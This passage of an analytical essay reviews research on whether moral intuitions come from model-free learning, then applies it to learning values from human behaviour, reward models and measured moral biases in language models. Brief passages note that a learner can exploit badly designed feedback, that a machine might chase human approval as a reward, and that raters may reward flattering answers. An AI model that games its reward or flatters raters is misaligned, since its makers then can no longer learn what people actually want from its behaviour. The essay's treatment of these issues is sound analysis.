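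One reply is that very little experience may be enough. Suppose every push turns out badly, with a value of −10, and the learning rate is 0.5. Under the learning rule described earlier, the cached value of pushing falls from 0 to −5 after one push, −8.75 after three, about −9.7 after five and about −10 after 50. A sheltered child and a playground bully could therefore end up with almost the same value if pushing turned out equally badly for both.

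The average outcome of pushing should still affect the value a child attaches to it. A boy who often gets the toy by pushing would attach a less negative value to it than a girl whose pushes always end in a scolding, which would fit the small difference in the online study. But this explanation comes after the fact, and if the theory can accommodate a difference in either direction, the study doesn't test it. Ayars considers another reply, that girls may be born more averse to violence, and answers that the explanation would then be innate dispositions instead of learning.

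Cushman's theory also predicts that typical ways of hurting people will seem worse than unusual ones. Ayars argues against the theory on the grounds that people object to pushing someone with a pole as much as with the hands, even though hardly anyone has a history of pushing people with poles. In support of the theory, Miller and colleagues describe a then-unpublished experiment in which people imagined firing a gun at someone. Their blood pressure rose more when they imagined pulling the trigger by hand than with a string. Here again, physical reactions seem to fit the theory better than moral judgments do.

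People could also learn by watching others, which matters because few adults have done most of the things they condemn. Ayars calls the evidence for this kind of learning tentative. Some brain-imaging studies find the relevant prediction-error signals when people watch someone else's rewards, and others do not.

None of these comparisons measured anyone's history of reward and punishment. Experimenters could test the claim directly by pairing an unfamiliar, harmless gesture with another person's distress and checking whether people came to think the gesture wrong. They could then stop the distress and see whether people still condemned the gesture. Until someone does this, Greene's claim about where the footbridge intuition comes from is plausible but largely untested.

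### Means and side effects

Cushman (2013) attributed the sense that harm is worse as a means than as a side effect to the subgoal "harm a person", which has a history of bad outcomes. Ayars's remaining objection is that anyone who diverts the trolley also knows it will kill a person, so Cushman has to explain why that history doesn't count against diverting the trolley too.

Perhaps model-free learning classifies actions only by what the agent intends. Miller and colleagues instead assume that an aversion can attach to an action defined by its foreseen results. In another of their experiments, people who disliked pretend violence also tended to condemn harm done as a side effect, with a correlation of 0.31.

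Alternatively, people may have been punished more for harm they intended than for harm they merely foresaw. Ayars finds this unlikely. A child who grabs something from a crowded shelf, knowing that the other things will fall and break, gets into trouble even without intending to break them. Adults excuse foreseen harm mainly when it was unavoidable and the benefit was large enough, and children rarely face such cases.

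Ayars also examines experiments by Cushman and Morris in which people learned values for goals, such as reaching a blue screen, and not just for particular buttons. The participants both intended and foresaw the blue screen, so the experiments can't show which of the two mattered. Ayars acknowledges that this objection largely doesn't apply to Crockett's pruning explanation, because it doesn't require a separate learning history for intended harm. Greene may be right that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm is a by-product of how the brain represents actions, but cached values alone don't yet explain it.

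### The two-step task

Most experiments that try to separate the two kinds of learning in people use a version of the two-step task. A participant chooses between two pictures. The left picture usually leads to a blue room and the right one to a yellow room, but about 30 percent of the time each leads to the other room, which is called a rare transition. Each room then gives a good or bad result, with odds that drift over time, so the participant has to keep learning.

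Suppose someone chooses the left picture, lands in the yellow room by a rare transition and gets a reward. A model-free learner credits the left picture and chooses it again. A model-based learner concludes that the yellow room is worth visiting and switches to the right picture, which leads there more often. After a common transition, both would repeat a rewarded choice. Researchers therefore treat a tendency to repeat rewarded choices after either type of transition as a sign of model-free learning. If the effect of the reward depends on the type of transition, they treat that as a sign of model-based learning.

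Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, used electric shocks as the bad outcome. They analyzed 36 people, who each completed 272 trials. In some blocks the shocks went to the participants themselves, and in others to a stranger. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to model-based learning, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete reliance). The average was 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger. Most of the difference came from trials after a shock, when people were quicker to abandon a choice that had hurt the stranger.

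People who more strongly rejected harming innocents for the greater good also tended to rely more on model-free learning when choosing for the stranger (r = 0.37). Of these results, this one comes closest to connecting model-free learning with the kind of judgment Greene wants to explain, but it is an exploratory finding from 36 people.

The study gave less support to a more specific prediction of Cushman's theory, that model-free learners should be especially sensitive to how unpleasant a harmful action would be to perform. The participants also judged 23 harmful actions, which varied in this unpleasantness and in how much suffering they caused. Lockwood and colleagues found no significant relation between model-free learning and sensitivity to unpleasantness, while several signs of model-free learning went with greater sensitivity to suffering. They note, correctly, that model-free learning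 responds directly to recent outcomes, but this also shows how much the task differs from the footbridge dilemma. Someone who stops choosing a picture after a single shock is revising a value quickly, whereas Greene's argument concerns values that people have built up over years and can't revise on demand.

Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, tested the other half of the theory, which links model-based learning to saving the greater number. In four of their eight studies, 1,096 people completed versions of the two-step task. Two of these versions used a related design without rare transitions. Months later, the participants judged pairs of dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice animals to develop a life-saving drug and whether it is acceptable to do so for a cosmetic. Approving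 of the killing in a single footbridge dilemma could reflect either concern for the five or a lack of concern about killing, so the researchers compared answers within pairs to give each person one score for weighing costs and benefits and another for avoiding harm.

The researchers describe their data as modest support for the prediction that model-based people weigh costs and benefits more. When they combined the task with questionnaires and logic puzzles, reasoning had no overall link to harm avoidance. This supports Greene's claim that there are two separate processes, but not the idea that the harm-avoiding process is model-free. If it were, people who lean toward model-free learning might be expected to avoid harm more, since the two-step score measures a balance between the two kinds of learning.

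All of this evidence is correlational, and the wider evidence is mixed. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) report in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* that only some studies find a link between reasoning and utilitarian choices, and that the link between intuition and moral rules is often small. In their own surveys, how much people relied on rules was independent of how much they relied on costs and benefits.

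Pictures and shocks don't involve much of a moral dilemma, so Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (2025), built one into the first step. Participants could send a runaway wagon full of pathogens toward a reservoir, where it might give about 100 people a disease that kills 2 percent of its victims, or down a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. Choosing the reservoir followed the rules against killing and disobeying orders, while choosing the closed track put fewer lives at risk. In 30 percent of cases, a computer error sent the wagon the other way. Each of the 130 participants made this choice 125 times.

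Participants showed signs of both kinds of learning. Both effects were small, with odds ratios of 1.08 for model-free learning and 1.09 for model-based learning, where 1 would mean no effect. After a common transition, people repeated their choice 90.2 percent of the time if it had ended well and 87.0 percent if it had ended badly. After a rare transition, the figures were 88.6 and 88.7 percent, as expected if the two kinds of learning had opposite effects that canceled out. The researchers can't entirely rule out that participants simply learned which key to press.

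Another, more basic problem is that the task treats people as model-free when they don't use the correct map, but someone who plans carefully with a mistaken map can make the same choices. Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge that apparently model-free choices may come from a different model. Their equations fitted choices for oneself and for the stranger equally well, which makes it less likely that a different model explains the difference between the two, but doesn't show that either set of choices was model-free.

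The devaluation experiments described earlier don't remove this doubt. People probably do some model-free learning, but no experiment here shows that a particular moral intuition comes from it. If intuitions come from unconscious models instead, Greene can still call them inflexible, but he can no longer give cached values as the exact cause.

### Learning which strategy to trust

People may also learn from experience how to make moral decisions in general. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, tested this in four experiments with 2,328 people. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas between following a moral rule and doing what seemed best after weighing costs and benefits, and read what happened after each choice. For one group, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly,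 while for the other group it was the reverse.

In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8 percent in the first dilemma to 68.2 percent in the last when such choices turned out well. It fell from 55.7 to 44.3 percent when they turned out badly.

Learning about single actions would not easily produce this pattern. Someone who pushes a man and sees it end badly may learn to avoid pushing, but that doesn't help them decide whether to buy stolen financial records to catch tax evaders. Someone who learns about strategies credits or blames the way they made the decision, and can apply the lesson to a case with nothing else in common. The researchers also varied whether the cost-benefit option meant acting or holding back, so learning to say "yes" every time would not have worked.

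Computer models suggested that most people in the group where cost-benefit choices succeeded learned about strategies, while most in the other group learned about acting versus holding back. The researchers think this may be because there is one cost-benefit strategy but many moral rules, and a good result from telling the truth is little evidence about the rule against killing.

The second experiment also looked for changes in feeling. Participants imagined doing harmless versions of violent acts, such as firing a prop gun, and the outcomes they had read about did not detectably change their reactions. But the outcomes did change how well they expected cost-benefit and rule-based choices to turn out in new dilemmas. This suggests model-based learning about strategies, although the researchers had not optimized the experiment to separate model-based from model-free learning, and participants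 may have adjusted their predictions to fit their feelings.

The result partly fits Greene's account, since choices changed while the aversion to violent acts stayed the same. It also suggests another source of deontological judgments. A person might refuse to break a rule because doing so for the greater good has gone wrong before, and they expect it to again. That judgment would rest on a prediction about outcomes, which new evidence could change.

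Some of the learning lasted beyond the experiment. In the fourth study, people who had learned about strategies took part, about two hours later on average, in what they believed was unrelated research by other scientists. The earlier learning affected the moral views they stated there and how they divided money between charities.

But the experimenters had written the outcomes. Two groups read the same dilemmas and learned opposite lessons, and two-thirds of participants thought the task was informative about the real world. This is a small-scale example of Greene's problem of bad data, which here distorted people's trust in cost-benefit reasoning as well as in rules.

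## What would this mean for learning values from human behavior?

In his 2017 paper, Greene borrows some language from machine learning and calls good feedback "value-aligned", which is close to how AI researchers describe systems that pursue what people want. But the learners in the paper are rats and people, and Greene does not discuss teaching values to machines. He comes closest in two asides. In one, he cites a far more sophisticated model-free program from 2015 and says that no such method can overcome unrepresentative data or misaligned feedback. In the other, he revises his comparison of intuition to a camera's automatic settings by imagining a "smart" camera that adjusts those settings according to which photos its owner keeps or deletes. Although this camera learns from human behavior, Greene uses it only to explain human intuition.

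### What Greene has said about machines

Greene has talked about ethics and machines elsewhere, though rarely about how a machine should treat human intuitions. In the Inner Cosmos interview *What do brains teach us about morality?* (2025), the host asked him where gut morality goes wrong on a global scale and suggested climate change, pandemics and AI risk. Greene discussed pandemics and climate change in his answer. Later, he repeated his view that people overgeneralize certain moral instincts.

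He was more specific in 2019, on the Future of Life Institute's *Human Cognition and the Nature of Intelligence with Joshua Greene*. He described experiments about a self-driving car that will kill nine people unless it swerves into a wall and kills its passenger. Some participants first imagined being one of the ten without knowing which. Almost all wanted the car to swerve, since that gave them a nine in ten chance of surviving instead of one in ten. They were then more likely than other participants to approve of a policy of minimizing deaths. Greene said that people with consequentialist inclinations like his would welcome this effect, and so would anyone who trusts the procedure. A machine that learned from these participants' answers would learn different values depending on what they had thought about just before answering.

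In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), Greene discussed delegating decisions to AI. He pointed out that an employer who tells someone to solve a problem doesn't add that they mustn't murder anybody, break any laws or spend all the company's money on it. These assumptions are loose and unstated but very important, and he expected them to make delegation hard once machines could act flexibly. A year earlier, he had written in the journal *Science* that people must make their values clear and consistent before putting them into machines (quoted in Science News, *Moral dilemma could put brakes on driverless cars*).

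### From choices to values

Some AI researchers hope to have machines learn values from human behavior instead of writing the values down. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what an agent values from what it does, given an assumption about how it chooses. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic version, in which the observer assumes that the agent always acts to get the most total reward. Even under that assumption, many sets of rewards explain the same behavior. If every reward were zero, for instance, any behavior would be optimal. Researchers therefore add further criteria to choose among the possible sets of rewards.

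People plainly don't always choose the best option, so many methods assume only that they choose better options with higher probability. For a choice between two actions, a common formula is:

P(first action) = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))

Δ is how much more the agent values the first action than the second, and β is how reliably the agent follows its values. When β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either action, and when β is very large, it almost always chooses the one it values more. This is the two-option case of the softmax function in Crockett's model. An observer can also use it to infer how much someone values an action from how often they choose it.

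The rat in the devaluation test keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Suppose, for illustration, that it presses 90 percent of the time and rests the other 10 percent, and that the observer assumes β is 1. The odds of pressing are 9 to 1, so the observer infers that pressing is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than resting. But the food is now worth nothing to the rat. If the effort makes pressing worth 0.5 less than resting, a rat that chose by its values would press only about 38 percent of the time.

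Watching 10,000 choices instead of 100 would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Changing β changes the size of the estimate (1.1 if β is 2, 4.4 if β is 0.5), but the estimate stays positive for any positive β. The formula allows for random mistakes, but a habit pushes the rat toward the same mistake every time.

### Modeling the mistakes

One remedy is to include the mistakes in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for giving in to temptation. Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. An observer whose model leaves out temptation concludes that she prefers donuts. An observer whose model includes it can infer that she would rather have reached the café, especially if she takes a longer route the next day to avoid the donut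 shop. The researchers also found that people shown choices like these took such failings into account when judging what someone wanted.

A similar model could give the rat a habit. If β stays at 1 and a term h represents the pull of the cached value, then Δ + h = 2.2, and the observer has to divide the 2.2 between value and habit. If the rat presses 98 percent of the time when it is hungry, the total rises to ln 49, or about 3.9. Provided the habit stays the same, hunger adds 1.7 to the value of pressing, but the original 2.2 could still be a habit or a real fondness for pressing levers. Greene's imaginary rat leaves a pile of uneaten pellets on the floor, which suggests that it doesn't want food, but a rat that enjoyed pressing for its own sake would leave the same pile.

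Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this point in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divide an agent into its values and its planner, the procedure that turns values into actions. Without assumptions about the planner, any behavior is compatible with any values. The rat may love pressing and plan perfectly, hate pressing and have a planner that always picks the worst option, or value nothing and just press. Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behavior doesn't solve the problem, because these three are about as simple as any and can be simpler than the true one, which has to describe both the rat's values and its particular mistakes. An observer therefore needs assumptions that behavior can't supply, including some about what counts as a mistake.

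The same difficulty arises with people. Greene told Inner Cosmos that patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion are much more likely than other people to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge. So were Buddhist monks in Tibet. In an unpublished study by one of his former students, about 80 percent of roughly 50 monks approved. Greene thinks the patients don't feel the usual horror, while the monks feel it but believe that a noble intention to save more lives can make the act acceptable. An observer who recorded only the verdicts would attribute the same values to both groups. Asking for reasons can sometimes help distinguish them, since some of the monks cited a Buddhist story about a ship's captain who kills one person to prevent a much greater harm.

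In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues published a method for learning both what a value means in a particular setting and how much weight each agent gives it. The method still depends on strong assumptions, namely that values are the main guide to an agent's behavior and that the agent combines them in a weighted sum. They tested it on simulated firefighting and on route choice in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. Researchers can compare the inferred values with those they gave the simulated agents, but they can't make that comparison for people.

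### Reward as a message

A learner can also misread praise and punishment. Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied how people teach with them in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), using tasks such as training a virtual dog. If a trainer gives the dog 1 point for each step toward a door and takes away half a point for each step back, a dog that maximized points could step forward and back forever, gaining half a point each round trip, and never reach the door. People often gave feedback that a learner could exploit in this way, because they had a strong bias toward using feedback to communicate which steps were right.

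This supports the deontologist's suggestion that a scolded child may be learning a rule and not just a cached value. The danger for a machine is that it will pursue human approval as a reward instead of treating it as evidence of what people want. One alternative is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by imitation and teaching in a game it plays with a person. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that this method doesn't produce an explicit description of what any particular value means.

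### Human ratings and language models

Companies train language models partly on human ratings. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same request, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. It usually uses the formula from the lever example, with Δ as the difference between the two scores. If 90 percent of raters prefer the answer against pushing the man, that answer scores 2.2 higher. The difference would be the same whether the raters held a considered principle or had a feeling they would disown on reflection. It would also be the same whether every rater leaned toward that answer or nine in ten were certain of it and the tenth was equally certain of the opposite.

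Greene's two problems, bad data and bad training, apply fairly directly here, though this extends his argument. The ratings would be bad data if raters mostly judged everyday requests and the model was later given moral problems unlike those requests. They would be bad training if raters rewarded answers for flattering them or for repeating their own group's beliefs. Hiring more raters from the same group would not solve the second problem.

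Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models' moral decisions with people's in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025). Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative US sample of 285 people. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When a moral rule conflicted with the greater good, the models favored doing nothing over acting more strongly than the people did, a tendency called omission bias.

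A second study, with 474 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that most of the models leaned toward answering "no", so their advice on the same dilemma could flip when the researchers reworded the question. People did not share this bias toward "no". A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit, also found both biases in the models.

The last study compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and traced the biases to the fine-tuning. This makes it less likely that the models simply absorbed them from human writing. But fine-tuning can include example answers and company policies as well as ratings, so the study doesn't show that the raters' intuitions caused the biases. Cushman explained the human omission bias by the way brains store the value of acting, but a chatbot could acquire a similar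 bias because its developers rewarded caution.

Many models have since become firmer about rules. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which one option broke a rule such as "do not kill". For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing that option was below half, and newer releases from most companies kept to the rules more than older ones did.

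The researchers then changed the descriptions but kept the available actions and main outcomes the same. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the suffering it would relieve more vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models, and the personal relationship had the smallest. The order was reversed in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, with shifts of 12.2 points for the relationship, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for the benefits.

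A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily react as people did to the changes. GPT-4o Mini matched the human verdict in 65 percent of cases and OpenHermes, a small open model, in only 35 percent, yet OpenHermes's judgments shifted more like people's for two of the three changes. The survey was small, and the tested models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the most capable. Still, the result is a reason to worry about bad data, because a developer who checks a model's answers on one set of cases learns little about how it will respond when the details change.

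Sauter and Schirmer could also make a model more or less sensitive to such details by adjusting its internal activity. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. Someone still has to decide which human reactions a model should copy.

### Is the aversion a mistake?

The rat's lever pressing is easy to call a mistake because few people think rats value levers for their own sake, but calling the aversion to pushing a man a mistake requires a moral view. In the trapdoor experiment by Greene's group, 31 percent of participants accepted pushing the man by hand, while 63 percent accepted dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. If, for illustration, we treat these shares as choice probabilities and set β to 1, the formula gives a value of −0.8 for the push and 0.5 for the trapdoor. Something about pushing therefore lowers its value by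 1.3, although the numbers of deaths and survivors are the same.

An observer who allows actions to have value in themselves can record the 1.3 as something people care about, while one who allows only these outcomes to matter has to treat it as error, whatever the participants think of it. The second observer has assumed consequentialism, and no amount of data about human behavior could correct that assumption. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that consequentialism is by far the most common approach in work on machines that reason about values, and they adopt it too. They mention one method that learns duty-like principles from people's preferences between actions, but it assumes that everyone shares those preferences.

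A person may also learn that their aversion came from childhood scoldings and still endorse it. People learn kindness partly through praise, and few would call their own kindness a bias for that reason. Greene could reply that people should test their feelings by impartial reflection, as in the self-driving car experiment. But that experiment asks people what they would selfishly want if they had an equal chance of being anyone involved, which makes the number of survivors decisive. Using it to correct human ratings would favor consequentialism again.

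The aversion could also be useful to a machine that makes mistakes. Suppose a machine calculates that killing one person will save five. If it is right, the killing saves a net four lives, and if it is wrong, one person dies for nothing. Counting only lives, the killing is worthwhile if such calculations are right more than one time in five. Now suppose that one situation in 1,000 is really like this, that the machine always recognizes it, and that it wrongly sees such a case in 1 percent of the others. In 1,000 situations it will recommend about 11 killings, and only one will be justified. That is less than one in five, so the machine should refuse to kill, even though it judges 99 percent of situations correctly.

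Greene can accept this, since he thinks even consequentialists should rely on good moral habits most of the time. His own example of what a machine has to understand without being told is a limit on actions, namely that it mustn't murder anybody while solving a problem. Because he would defend this limit by its results, he would have a reason to lift it if the machine's calculations became reliable enough, whereas someone who thinks killing an innocent person is wrong in itself would not.
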